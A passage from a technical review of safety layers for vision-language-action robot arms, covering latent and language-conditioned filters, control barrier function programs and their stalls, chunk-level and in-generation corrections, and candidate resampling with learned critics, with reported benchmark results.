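| Adjusts the action, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The classifier caused no spills here, but it made the arm stop working, which a test that counted only spills would not have shown. Training on ordinary actions still mattered for safety. In a separate test, a filter without that training let the bag spill in 20% of trials.

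An exact V would identify every state from which the robot can still avoid failure. The trained V is an approximation built on a learned representation and learned predictions, so Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. The boundary also depends on what the labellers could see. If water runs under the laptop, out of view of the cameras, the labellers will mark the image as safe and the filter will learn to allow that outcome.

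### One filter for many rules

A filter trained on spilled sweets does not learn rules about laptops. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tests whether one latent filter can take a rule as text, such as "avoid the wine bottle", and enforce whichever rule it receives. The paper compares this general filter with filters each trained on a single rule. It also compares versions that receive the true positions of objects from the simulator with versions that receive camera images, which the vision-language part of π0.5 encodes together with the rule.

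In two of the simulated tasks, the arm had to move a block or wipe dirt off a table without touching one or two named objects. The results table covers 50 scenes per task. Wiping success is the share of dirt removed, and the intervention rate is the share of time steps in which the filter overrode the action.

| Task | Input | Filter | Success | Collision | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
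| Move block | – | None | 100% | 76% | – |
| Move block | True state | One per rule | 62% | 48% | 17.7% |
| Move block | True state | General | 60% | 46% | 8.8% |
| Move block | Cameras | One per rule | 54% | 56% | 18.6% |
| Move block | Cameras | General | 40% | 46% | 18.4% |
| Wipe table | – | None | 62% | 84% | – |
| Wipe table | True state | One per rule | 14.9% | 18% | 20.4% |
| Wipe table | True state | General | 8.6% | 48% | 19.4% |
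| Wipe table | Cameras | One per rule | 6.4% | 58% | 17.9% |
| Wipe table | Cameras | General | 6.4% | 72% | 12.5% |

With the block, the general filter prevented collisions about as well as the specialised ones. The difference between 46% and 48% is a single scene. In wiping, the specialised filters were clearly safer, but every filter prevented most of the work. None of these collision rates would be acceptable for water and a laptop. Even with perfect knowledge of where everything was, the filters failed to prevent a collision in 18 to 48% of scenes, so better cameras alone would not solve the problem.

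The general filter did better in a third task, where the rule specified which coloured block to pick up next and the arm's controller always reached for a wrong one. With three blocks and camera input, it kept to the right order in 80% of scenes, versus 74% for the specialised filters. With four blocks, the rates fell to 64% and 50%, and the filters overrode about 70% of the actions and almost never completed the stack.

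Tabbara and colleagues also checked whether the general filter followed the rule or avoided everything. In the block-moving task, they steered the arm towards one object that the rule named and one that it didn't. The arm touched the permitted object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects that were not in the filter's training scenes, it touched the permitted object in 60% of runs and the forbidden one in 52%, so the filter hardly distinguished between them. Naming a laptop in the rule might therefore do little to protect it if the training scenes didn't include it.

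Even the filters with camera input learned what counts as danger from exact distances in the simulator. To test whether vision-language models could make that judgement instead, the researchers showed eleven of them 250 images of violations and 250 safe images. The most accurate, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% of the violations but also flagged 64.4% of the safe images. Two others labelled every image safe.

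## Correcting an action at the boundary

When a proposed action would shrink the margin h too far, the layer has to replace it with a different one. The standard method, the control barrier function (CBF), limits how fast h may fall and tightens the limit as the boundary gets closer. If the layer waited to block an action until it would take h below zero, an arm moving at full speed might not be able to stop in the space that remains.

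### The condition and the program

The method needs a description of how the robot responds to commands. The usual form is

ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u

where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the command. f(x) is the change that would happen without any command, such as falling, and B(x) converts the command into motion. For an arm that follows velocity commands exactly, f is zero.

The CBF condition is

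ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under the command u. The designer chooses α, which must rise with h and equal zero when h is zero. The margin may therefore fall quickly while it is large, but it must not fall on the boundary. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) defines a CBF as an h for which every state has at least one command that meets this condition.

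The condition keeps the robot in the safe set because h changes continuously. To become negative it would have to pass through zero, and at zero the condition forbids any further decrease. Control engineers call this property forward invariance: a system that starts in the set stays in it. If α(h) = ah for some positive number a, the condition also gives a minimum margin at every later time t:

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at)

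The right-hand side gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it.

Many commands usually satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the model's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

This is a quadratic program (QP), which means that it minimises a squared quantity under constraints that are linear in u. Computers solve small ones in well under a millisecond. With a single constraint, the answer even has a formula, which Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give for general systems. For a robot whose command is its velocity, the filter first computes

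η = ∇h · u_model + α(h)

where ∇h points in the direction in which the margin grows fastest. If η is zero or positive, the proposal already meets the condition and passes unchanged. If η is negative, the filter outputs

u = u_model − (η / ‖∇h‖²) ∇h

The correction acts only along ∇h, directly away from the obstacle. It leaves any sideways part of the proposed motion unchanged and adds no sideways motion.

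### A point robot and a round obstacle

Suppose a point robot at (0, 0) proposes a velocity of (1, 0) metres per second. A round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres has its centre at (1, 0). Let h be the squared distance to the centre minus the squared radius, and let α(h) = h:

h(x, y) = (x − 1)² + y² − 0.25

At the start, h = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and ∇h = (−2, 0). If the robot moves forward at speed v, the margin h changes at a rate of −2v, so the condition is −2v + 0.75 ≥ 0. The filter therefore caps the speed at 0.375 metres per second and does not change the direction.

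At (0.4, 0), h = 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 and ∇h = (−1.2, 0). The cap is now 0.11 / 1.2, or about 0.09 metres per second. Since the model keeps proposing full speed, the robot always moves at the cap, so h shrinks exactly as 0.75e^(−t).

| Time | Distance to the surface | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 cm | 37.5 cm/s |
| 1.9 s | 10 cm | 9.2 cm/s |
| 5 s | 5 mm | 5 mm/s |
| 10 s | 0.03 mm | 0.03 mm/s |

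The robot never collides and never gets past the obstacle. After five seconds an observer would say that it had stopped.

A larger α lets the robot keep its full speed until it is closer to the surface, but the robot still approaches the same point, (0.5, 0). With α(h) = 10h, it may drive at full speed until it is 11 centimetres from the surface. It then brakes hard and moves slowly towards that point.

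### What has to be true

The proof needs a correct model of the robot's motion, correct positions, a command that satisfies all the constraints, and updates that come fast enough. The robot must also start in the safe set. The example shows how each of the first four conditions can fail.

The point robot changes speed instantly, but a real robot has mass and cannot. To stop from 1 metre per second in 11 centimetres, it has to decelerate at at least about 4.5 metres per second squared. If its motors cannot manage that, it hits the obstacle even though every command it received was permitted. To prevent this, h would have to depend on speed as well as position.

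An error in position is simpler. If the obstacle is 10 centimetres closer than the camera shows, the robot touches it at (0.4, 0), while the filter still calculates a margin of 0.11 and permits a speed of 9 centimetres per second.

The point robot always has a permitted command, because standing still satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more. A robot may not have one if an obstacle is approaching it, its motors have limited speed, or the filter enforces constraints that conflict. When no command is permitted, the program has no solution and the designer has to decide what the robot does. The filter described in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) then executes the model's original action and records the event, which leaves the arm unprotected.

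In practice, the robot holds each command until the filter computes the next one. With α(h) = h, a robot close to the surface is allowed to move fast enough to cover the remaining distance in about one second, so the filter has to update more often than that. With α(h) = 10h, that time drops to about a tenth of a second. Raising α to let the robot work faster therefore requires a filter that updates more often.

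Agarwal's proof assumes a fixed hazard, exact positions and shapes, and continuous control. He notes that the real system relaxes these conditions: it estimates shapes from depth cameras, holds each command for a control step, and only approximates how the wrist and forearm move. He therefore treats the drop in collisions as an experimental result, not a consequence of the proof.

### Stalls

The point robot shows why a conflict between intent and boundary can persist. The program doesn't compare one step with the previous one, so the same proposal gets the same correction indefinitely. Control engineers would call the point (0.5, 0) an undesired equilibrium because the robot comes to rest there only because of the filter.

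This stall is fragile, and in practice a little noise is enough to free the robot. If the robot reaches the surface slightly off centre, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle and leaves the part that runs along the surface. The robot slides sideways, its offset doubles about every third of a second, and it soon passes the obstacle. The stall occurs at a saddle point, which attracts the robot from straight ahead but repels it to either side.

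Stalls become serious when the model also corrects sideways drift. Suppose it learned from demonstrations that ran along the line y = 0 and now proposes (1, −ky), so that it steers back to the line whenever it is off it. Close to the stall point, the robot's sideways velocity along the surface is then

ẏ ≈ (2 − k)y

If k is below 2, the robot still slides off. If k is above 2, it returns to the stall point after every disturbance. With k = 4, it does so from anywhere on the front of the obstacle within 60 degrees of the stall point. The filter therefore traps the robot more reliably when the model is better at returning to its learned path.

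Reis and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They replace the learned model with a function V that measures how far the robot is from its goal, and their program looks for an action that reduces V while obeying the CBF condition. If no action does both, the program relaxes the requirement to reduce V and still enforces the CBF condition. A stall on the boundary is stable if V curves more sharply there than the obstacle does, after scaling for the steepness of V and the barrier function. In their example, V counts horizontal distance from the goal six times as heavily as vertical distance, and a round obstacle stands directly above the goal. Robots that approached from above came to rest on top of the obstacle, and even one that started well off to the side failed to reach the goal.

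Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) analyse a further weakness of programs that include V in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*. Because progress is optional, the robot can also stall in open space, far from any obstacle. Their modified program computes only a correction to an existing controller, which eliminates those stalls and one type of stall on the boundary. Another type is harder to remove. They show that when a round obstacle lies between the robot and the goal, a stall exists on the side of the obstacle away from the goal, however heavily the original program penalises a lack of progress.

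The filters for VLAs do not use V and instead correct commands from a separate controller. Mestres and colleagues study this arrangement. In their setting, all the unwanted resting points lie on the boundary, and their positions do not depend on α or on which valid h describes the safe set. Changing α or h therefore cannot remove a stall, which is why the point robot stopped at the same place with α(h) = 10h. They also show that, for a robot in a plane with one bounded obstacle, saddle points outnumber stable stalls by exactly one if every resting point is one of these two kinds, so there is always at least one saddle point. In three dimensions, a robot can also circle forever on the surface of an obstacle.

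These theorems assume that the controller would reach its goal from any starting point without the filter. Nobody has proved that for a VLA, so the counts do not directly apply to one. The theory is incomplete even for simple systems. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems and Affine Control Barrier* (2026) gives conditions for stalls, runaway motion and guaranteed arrival when a linear system meets a single straight boundary. Kiss, Mestres and Mousavi (2026) write in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* that a full account is still missing for most of the simplest combinations of system and constraint.

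### Remedies from control theory

Reis and colleagues remove boundary stalls by rotating V around the goal. As the robot nears the obstacle, an extra constraint prevents the direction of progress from pointing straight into it. They prove that no boundary stalls remain, and every simulated robot reached the goal. The method requires a formula for V that the program can rotate, which a VLA does not provide because it supplies only actions.

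A second remedy changes the controller. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) trains it with the filter in place, so that training favours commands that still lead to the goal after correction. Before training, robots from a whole region of starting points got stuck on a round obstacle. Afterwards, all the simulated robots reached the goal. Their paths suggest that one unstable resting point remains, which is the best possible result for a linear controller with this kind of filter.

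A layer can also detect repetition, which the program itself does not track. *ProbeAct* does this for failed grasps, using the same h as the point robot. After a first failure, the system pushes the arm back and lets the model try again. If the arm fails again in the same region, the system treats the place as a trap and puts a permanent CBF zone around it. The zone is for recovery, and the system switches it off while the arm grasps or carries an object. A safety layer could similarly count how often it corrects the same motion in the same place, and hand over to a planner or a person after a few repetitions.

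### The VLSA filter in operation

The VLSA filter of Hu and colleagues applies this program to a real VLA. To measure the gap between the gripper's ellipsoid and the obstacle's, it uses a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid, and h is the smallest distance from that plane to the obstacle. As long as h is positive, the plane separates the two. The program can change both the command and the tilt of the plane at each step, so the gripper can use more of the free space than a fixed plane would allow.

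The resulting program has a single linear constraint. The control loop runs at 20 steps per second, and the program takes 0.356 milliseconds per step on a desktop graphics card, less than 2% of the control cycle.

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, which consists of 32 scenes with 50 episodes each. They ran π0.5 both with displacement commands alone and with displacement and rotation commands together.

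| Commands | Filter | Collision avoided | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement only | None | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Displacement only | VLSA | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Displacement and rotation | None | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Displacement and rotation | VLSA | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The filter improved success, according to the paper, because the unfiltered arm knocked over obstacles, which then hid or blocked the object it was supposed to pick up. The gain therefore depends on scenes where a collision also spoils the task. On the long tasks with rotation, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the filter. The paper does not explain this drop, but it notes generally that corrections can move the arm into positions the model rarely saw in training, from which it may fail to finish the task.

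The two columns do not show how often the arm completed the task and avoided collisions in the same episode. With displacement commands, that share could be anything from 46% to 68%. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) reran the filter with π0.5 in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* and counted such episodes directly. The arm avoided collisions in 64.7% of runs, completed the task in 62.8%, and did both in 47.2%. That is a large improvement on an unprotected arm, but more than half the runs still had a collision, a task failure or both.

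The filter covers only one obstacle and only the gripper, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough for fast-moving obstacles. They ran the filter on a real arm in two tasks, each with two levels of difficulty, but they present the results as a video without counts.

Agarwal extends the coverage to the wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the same program, which still takes at most 2.2 milliseconds on a laptop processor in 99% of steps. The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected. The model commands only the gripper, so the filter has to estimate how each link will move when the gripper does. It assumes the arm will make the smallest joint movement that produces the commanded motion, but the arm's controller may choose a different one.

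It is hard to tell from these results how often such filters stall. Across all tasks, the VLSA filter slightly reduced the average number of steps per episode, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that the filter keeps the arm from getting stuck. Permanent stalls are therefore probably not the usual outcome on SafeLIBERO. An arm moves in three dimensions and its model's output is noisy, so it has many chances to get past a saddle point. But the average does not distinguish episodes in which the arm stalled from those in which it dropped the object, and none of these papers counts stalls.

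### Adding a way round

Park, Hong and colleagues designed their own filter for the case in which corrections keep the arm safe beside an obstacle but give it no way past. It reads the whole action chunk and adds up the displacements to predict the gripper's path. If that path enters the obstacle's ellipsoid or comes too close to it, the software generates one route to the left and one to the right. Each route has three waypoints: where to leave the original path, where to clear the obstacle and where to rejoin the path. A score then ranks them:

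J = C + P − 0.3L − 0.5D

C rewards distance from the obstacle, and P rewards progress along the model's path. L penalises longer detours, and D penalises departure from what the model proposed.

The filter adds the winning route to the quadratic program as a preference. The program then chooses the command with the smallest total distance from the model's command and from a command towards the next waypoint, and its choice must still satisfy the CBF condition. For the point robot, the two routes would be mirror images with equal scores, and either would end the stall by supplying the sideways motion that the ordinary program never adds.

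Safe success rose only slightly, from 47.2% to 49.7% (159 of 320 runs instead of 151), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arm did better in one group of tasks (44 safe successes instead of 33, out of 80) and worse in another (54 instead of 59). The average run also took about 8% more steps. Either the routes often fail to help or stalls were not the main cause of failure in these scenes. The published results don't show which, because they don't include how often the original path was blocked.

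### Reshaping the action space

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that uses ATACOM, a method from reinforcement learning. The layer constructs a space that contains only safe motions and translates every proposed action into it, instead of searching for the permitted action nearest to the proposal.

ATACOM treats the robot's safe configurations as a surface, called the constraint manifold. At any point on this surface, the directions that run along it form the tangent space. ATACOM maps each of the model's commands into the tangent space, so the resulting motion keeps to the constraints whatever the model outputs.

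ATACOM needs nearly the same ingredients as a CBF, namely the robot's state, a motion model of the form ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u, and constraints that vary smoothly. Its guarantee therefore fails under similar conditions, for example if the layer has the wrong position for the table. The main practical difference is that the CBF's quadratic program leaves safe commands unchanged and makes the smallest change to other commands that satisfies the condition, whereas ATACOM passes all commands through its translation.

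Tölle and colleagues tested the layer on a real arm that plays air hockey, controlled by Octo, a general-purpose robot model. The arm had to hit a puck into a goal while keeping its tool on the table surface, avoiding collisions with the table, and staying within its joint limits. They trained Octo on demonstrations that respected these constraints, but without the layer the arm still violated them heavily, and the violations grew worse as training went on. With the layer, the arm stayed within the constraints at every stage of training and scored more often.

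This is good evidence that safe demonstrations alone do not produce a safe model. It is weaker evidence about the layer itself because it comes from one task with permanent constraints. The constraints the paper names also put no obstacle between the arm and the puck, so the test does not show whether the arm would stall in front of one.

Someone also had to write those constraints by hand. That is reasonable for an air-hockey table, which never changes, but not for a kitchen where objects move every day. Tölle and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could supply the constraints for each scene. The VLSA filter attempts this for a single obstacle.

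## Correcting a whole plan or choosing another

Correcting one action at a time works poorly for an action chunk because each action is a displacement from where the previous one ended. If a filter pushes the gripper 3 centimetres to the left during the second action to avoid a bottle, the remaining actions do not compensate, and the gripper stays 3 centimetres left of its planned path until the model runs again on new images.

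In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) also criticise the timing of filters that check only the next action. Such a filter does nothing until a collision is close, then has to make a large correction. By that time, the arm may be in a position from which no safe action is left. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that correcting consecutive actions separately can make the arm jerk.

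A layer can instead correct the whole chunk after the model generates it, correct the chunk during generation, or discard it and execute another.

### Filtering the finished chunk

*LIBERO-Safety* is mainly a benchmark of 75 simulated tasks, but it also describes a filter for whole chunks. The filter predicts where each command in the chunk would take the arm, then solves for all the commands at once:

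minimise Σ‖u_k − u_k,model‖² + λ Σ‖u_k − u_(k−1)‖² + ρ Σ ξ_k

subject to h_(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ)h_k − ξ_k and ξ_k ≥ 0 at every step k

The first sum keeps the commands close to the model's, and the second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring commands. The constraint is the CBF condition for a robot that moves in steps. In one step, a margin of 10 centimetres may shrink to 1 centimetre if γ = 0.9, but only to 9 centimetres if γ = 0.1.

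The filter minimises the sum of the squared corrections, so it starts correcting early. Suppose the gripper has to be 5 centimetres further left by the tenth action. A single correction gives a sum of 5² = 25, whereas half a centimetre per action gives 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. The filter therefore spreads the detour over the chunk. It can do this only for obstacles that the arm would reach within the chunk, which covers half a second for π0.5 on the LIBERO tasks.

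The slack term ξ_k lets the program break the constraint, but with a penalty set by ρ that strongly discourages it. The filter can therefore return an answer even when no chunk satisfies the constraint, though that answer may cross the boundary.

The evidence for this filter is a single demonstration on a real arm. π0 had to move a blue bowl to a white plate, with a fragile bottle in the direct path. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter, but went around it and finished the task when the filter was on. Cui and colleagues write that the filter greatly reduces jerky corrections, but they give no collision rates, success rates or smoothness measurements for it.

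### Correcting the chunk during generation

π0, π0.5 and many other VLAs generate a chunk by flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into actions in several small steps. *FASTER* (2026) describes the usual version. During training, the software takes a demonstrated chunk Â and random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

A^τ = τε + (1 − τ)Â

At τ = 1 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 0 it is the demonstrated chunk. A network v receives the mixture, the value of τ and the robot's observations o, and learns to output the difference ε − Â. To generate a new chunk, the model starts from fresh noise and subtracts a fraction of the network's output at each step. With the typical ten steps, this is

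A^(τ−0.1) = A^τ − 0.1 · v(o, A^τ, τ)

For example, if a chunk is one number, the noise is 3, and the right action is 1, a perfect network outputs 2 at every step. Each step subtracts 0.2, so the value is 2.4 after three steps and 1 after ten.

English and colleagues add a safety check after each step. The software adds up the displacements in the half-finished chunk to predict the gripper's path. At each point on the path, it calculates the distance between an ellipsoid around the gripper and a sphere around each obstacle, then subtracts a safety margin of 1 centimetre. If the remaining distance shrinks too fast between any two points, a solver finds the smallest change to the displacements that keeps the rate within the limit along the whole path. For ten actions in three dimensions, the solver handles 30 variables in less than a millisecond.

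The model then continues from the corrected chunk. If the correction moved the gripper to the left of a bottle, the remaining steps can adjust the later actions so the gripper still reaches the bowl. The model can't adjust for the correction after the final step, because no steps remain.

English and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO and compared it with Hu and colleagues' VLSA filter, which corrects single actions.

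| Method | Collision avoided | Task success | Success on long tasks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% | 278 |
| VLSA filter | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% | 262 |
| Correction during generation | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% | 300 |

English and colleagues attribute the large gain on long tasks to the model's chance to adapt. The comparison is uneven, though, because their method received the obstacles' true positions from the simulator, while the figures for the VLSA filter match those Hu and colleagues published for a filter that located obstacles with cameras.

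The time limits also seem to differ between the runs with and without correction. On one object task, π0.5 without a filter never succeeded and averaged exactly 300 steps, which suggests a 300-step limit. With correction during generation, the same task with the obstacle placed differently averaged 484 steps. An arm with more time can finish more tasks, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

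The method protects only the gripper. On one object task, it avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for the VLSA filter. English and colleagues suspect the ellipsoid was too small for some shapes.

There is also a result from a real arm. Sinaei, Wu and Ebeigbe (2026), in *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, modify the generation steps of π0 in a similar way, but they merge the margins along the chunk into one smooth number. The usual formula for this is

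h = −(1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κh_i)

where h_i are the separate margins and κ sets how closely h follows the smallest of them. For margins of 5 and 6 centimetres and κ = 1, h is about 4.7. The result is always slightly below the smallest margin, so the merging makes the filter a little more cautious.

In more than 150 trials, the arm stayed out of the forbidden regions 15.0% of the time without a filter, 68.2% with a filter on the finished output, and 100% with correction during generation. Task success was 75.0%, 68.2% and 77.4%, respectively, which supports the claim that correction during generation disturbs the task less than filtering the finished output. The forbidden regions were planes and spheres the researchers had defined, so the test doesn't measure how well the system finds real obstacles. A perfect score also doesn't rule out violations, since 60 trials without one, for example, would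 still be compatible with a true violation rate of about 5%.

Yang, Jang and Han (2025) argue in *SafeFlowMatcher* that interfering with a half-finished plan can distort the path or trap it before it reaches its goal. Their planner generates a complete path before correcting it with a CBF program. Like Dai, Yang and colleagues' *Safe Flow Matching* (2025), it is a flow-matching motion planner. English and colleagues point out that such planners need training for each task, unlike a general VLA, so it is unclear how far the objection applies to VLAs.

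The one-number example shows why it might. After three steps the value is 2.4, although it will end at 1. Checking the half-finished value can therefore lead to a correction for a collision that the finished chunk would not have caused, or miss one that it would. English and colleagues check the half-finished chunk directly.

A possible improvement is to estimate the finished chunk at each step and check that instead. In the example, subtracting the remaining 0.7 × 2 from 2.4 gives the correct value of 1. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this kind of estimate in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* to make each new chunk join smoothly onto the actions the robot is already executing. Their correction has a simple formula and adds little computation. In simulated tasks where each chunk arrived four control steps late, it raised the success rate from 49.0%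 to 68.3%. They did not test it on safety, and joining smoothly can conflict with safety when the actions already under way lead towards an obstacle.

### Executing another chunk

Because flow matching starts from random noise, the same model can produce different action chunks for the same situation. A safety layer can generate several candidates, predict the result of each and execute a safe one. Wu and colleagues used this approach to make a robot arm follow its written plan. Bolla used it for safety and examined how accurate the predictions must be.

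At each decision, his filter uses its exact copy of the simulator in the following steps.

1. It simulates the model's first chunk. If the chunk breaks no safety rule, the robot executes it.
2. Otherwise the filter simulates 15 more chunks from the same model and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
3. If all 16 are unsafe, the filter also simulates two fallbacks. One lifts the gripper by about 2 centimetres, and the other also moves it about 1.2 centimetres away from the nearest object that is not part of the task. The robot executes a fallback if it leads to fewer violations than the best candidate.

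The safety rules come from SafeVLA-Bench. Bolla ran each episode with and without the filter, starting from the same layout and random noise. With the filter, the share of episodes without a safety violation rose for all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model | Tasks | Pairs of runs | Gain in safety rate | Made safe | Made unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Spatial | 400 | 11.5 points | 46 | 0 |
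| π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | 200 | 23.5 points | 50 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 12.6 points | 64 | 1 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-10 | 500 | 23.0 points | 122 | 7 |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 14.8 points | 74 | 0 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus-Spatial | 210 | 15.7 points | 33 | 0 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus-10 | 210 | 25.7 points | 55 | 1 |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa, three tasks | 107 | 30.8 points | 33 | 0 |

LIBERO-Spatial tests short tasks with varied object positions, LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks, and LIBERO-Plus adds disturbances to both. The filter rarely intervened. With π0.5, it replaced the first chunk at 3.6% of decisions on LIBERO-Spatial and 4.9% on LIBERO-10. On LIBERO-10, it lowered π0.5's success rate from 88.0% to 83.0% but raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful from 62.0% to 81.5%.

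The RoboCasa figure deserves less weight than the others. One task, setting a mug under a coffee machine, accounts for 24 of the 33 rescued runs. Bolla chose that task after an exploratory run, and π0.5 succeeded at it only 8.5% of the time without the filter.

### Detecting danger and ranking actions

No robot in a kitchen has an exact simulator of that kitchen, so a practical version needs a learned predictor. Bolla trained six networks, called critics, to estimate the probability that a chunk would break a rule. The training data were the simulator's labels for all 16 candidates at 46,202 decisions. Five critics received the candidate chunk and information about the scene, while the sixth received only the scene information.

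Bolla scored the critics by AUROC, the probability that a critic gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across all test decisions, the five critics that received the candidate scored between 0.778 and 0.864, and the critic that never received it also scored 0.864.

The score therefore mostly reflects how dangerous the situation is. Suppose the gripper is next to a glass at one moment and above an empty table at another. A critic can earn a high AUROC by rating all 16 chunks next to the glass as dangerous and all 16 above the table as safe. But the filter has to choose among the 16 chunks next to the glass.

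Bolla therefore calculated AUROC separately for each "contested" decision, meaning one with both safe and unsafe candidates, and averaged the results. On this measure, the five critics scored only 0.551 to 0.560. When the first chunk at a contested decision was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe replacement 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random pick. Training a critic specifically to rank candidates did not help.

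Predicting the future explicitly worked no better. A network that forecasts the positions of objects scored 0.571 within a decision. Bolla also tried Cosmos Policy, which generates images of the expected result. Its predictions of where disturbed objects would end up had a median error of 6.5 millimetres, slightly worse than the 5.8 millimetres from assuming nothing would move. A hand-written rule that preferred the chunk keeping the gripper farthest from other objects also ranked candidates no better than the critics.

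These results show that a high AUROC over mixed situations is poor evidence that a predictor can choose safe actions. A layer with such a predictor could still reasonably use it to decide when to stop. The results don't rule out that a learned predictor could rank actions, because the critics had few examples of the distinction they needed to learn. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions were contested, and all of them came from one model.

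### Millimetres matter

Even a perfect simulator would need accurate object positions. To measure how much position errors matter, Bolla kept the exact simulator but shifted every object the robot was not touching by a small random distance before each prediction.

As error grew, the filter's ability to choose a safe replacement deteriorated long before its ability to detect danger. On saved decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, the AUROC for detecting an unsafe first chunk was still 0.95 at a median error of 2.35 millimetres. But for the rule against moving other objects alone, the share of contested decisions in which the filter picked a safe replacement fell from 100% to 61%, compared with 28% for a random pick.

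In complete episodes, a median position error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the filter's safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. The loss on LIBERO-10 is uncertain because its confidence interval overlaps the exact simulator's. Part of the loss on both benchmarks comes from the 5-millimetre limit on moving other objects. If the position error alone exceeds this limit, the simulator counts the object as already displaced and cannot report a new violation. When Bolla removed this effect, the losses fell to 39% on LIBERO-Spatial and 21% on LIBERO-10.

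The median error also leaves out the mistakes that matter most. Bolla trained a network to read positions from camera images, and its median error for objects outside the task was only 0.56 millimetres. But one reading in ten was off by at least 3.4 millimetres, and errors were larger for the objects the robot was handling. With this network, the filter's safety gain was 6.5 points smaller than with random errors of about the same median. The average accuracy in a camera's specification is therefore a poor guide to whether this kind of filter will work.

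### When every candidate is unsafe

Even a perfect predictor can only choose among the candidates the model generates. When π0.5's first chunk was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe at 43% of decisions on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% on LIBERO-10. Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 64 reduced the number of decisions with no safe candidate by only a quarter.

The candidates differ in their random noise, but they come from the same model in the same situation, so they tend to share the same mistake. Bolla tried several ways to obtain a safe candidate at 106 decisions where all 16 were unsafe. Fresh noise worked in 6% of cases. Changing the situation worked more often, in 66% of cases when the arm was first held still and 76% when it was first moved.

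This explains why fallbacks are so useful. Bolla reran the filter, first with only the other candidates and then with only the two fallbacks. The gains below are calculated from the differences he reports.

| What the filter may use | Gain on LIBERO-Spatial | Gain on LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Other candidates only | 5.7 points | 14.0 points |
| Fallbacks only | 10.7 points | 20.0 points |
| Both | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |

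For π0.5, lifting the arm at the right moment therefore achieves most of what the full filter does, and the confidence intervals are consistent with no difference between the two. The main drawback is that success on LIBERO-10 falls by 7.0 points instead of 5.0. A designer could leave out the 15 extra candidates and avoid the difficult problem of ranking them. The filter would still have to predict whether the first chunk or a fallback is safer, and Bolla made that comparison only with the exact simulator.

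The study has one author and was done entirely in simulation. The method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, and attempts to do this failed on two other benchmarks. The method is also too slow for a real robot. Even when the first chunk was safe, the check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, which is longer than the time the robot spends moving between decisions.

### The price of a wrong intervention

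With an exact simulator, the filter almost never made a safe run unsafe. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a layer intervenes based on learned predictions. The paper is about task failure rather than safety, but deciding when to override the model is a similar problem in both cases. Its layer steps in when the arm stops making progress, and its planner has no rule against collisions.

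The researchers recorded 200 runs of π0.5 per task and labelled each a success or a failure. They used these runs to train a network that estimates how close the arm is to finishing the task. When estimated progress is poor, a planner creates many variations of π0.5's current chunk of actions. A small world model, trained on the same runs and on human demonstrations, predicts the outcome of each variation. The robot executes the first few actions of the best one, and π0.5 then resumes control.

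Crosby and colleagues tested the system on ten simulated tasks with altered starting positions, using 3,000 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair had the same starting conditions and random noise. Success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The system prevented 369 failures but caused 102 others.

The monitor raised an alarm in 94% of the runs that π0.5 would have failed and in 16% of those it would have completed. Most runs would have succeeded without intervention, so that 16% amounts to roughly 350 unnecessary interventions, about three in ten of which made the run fail. The planner rescued just under half of the roughly 770 failing runs in which the monitor raised an alarm.

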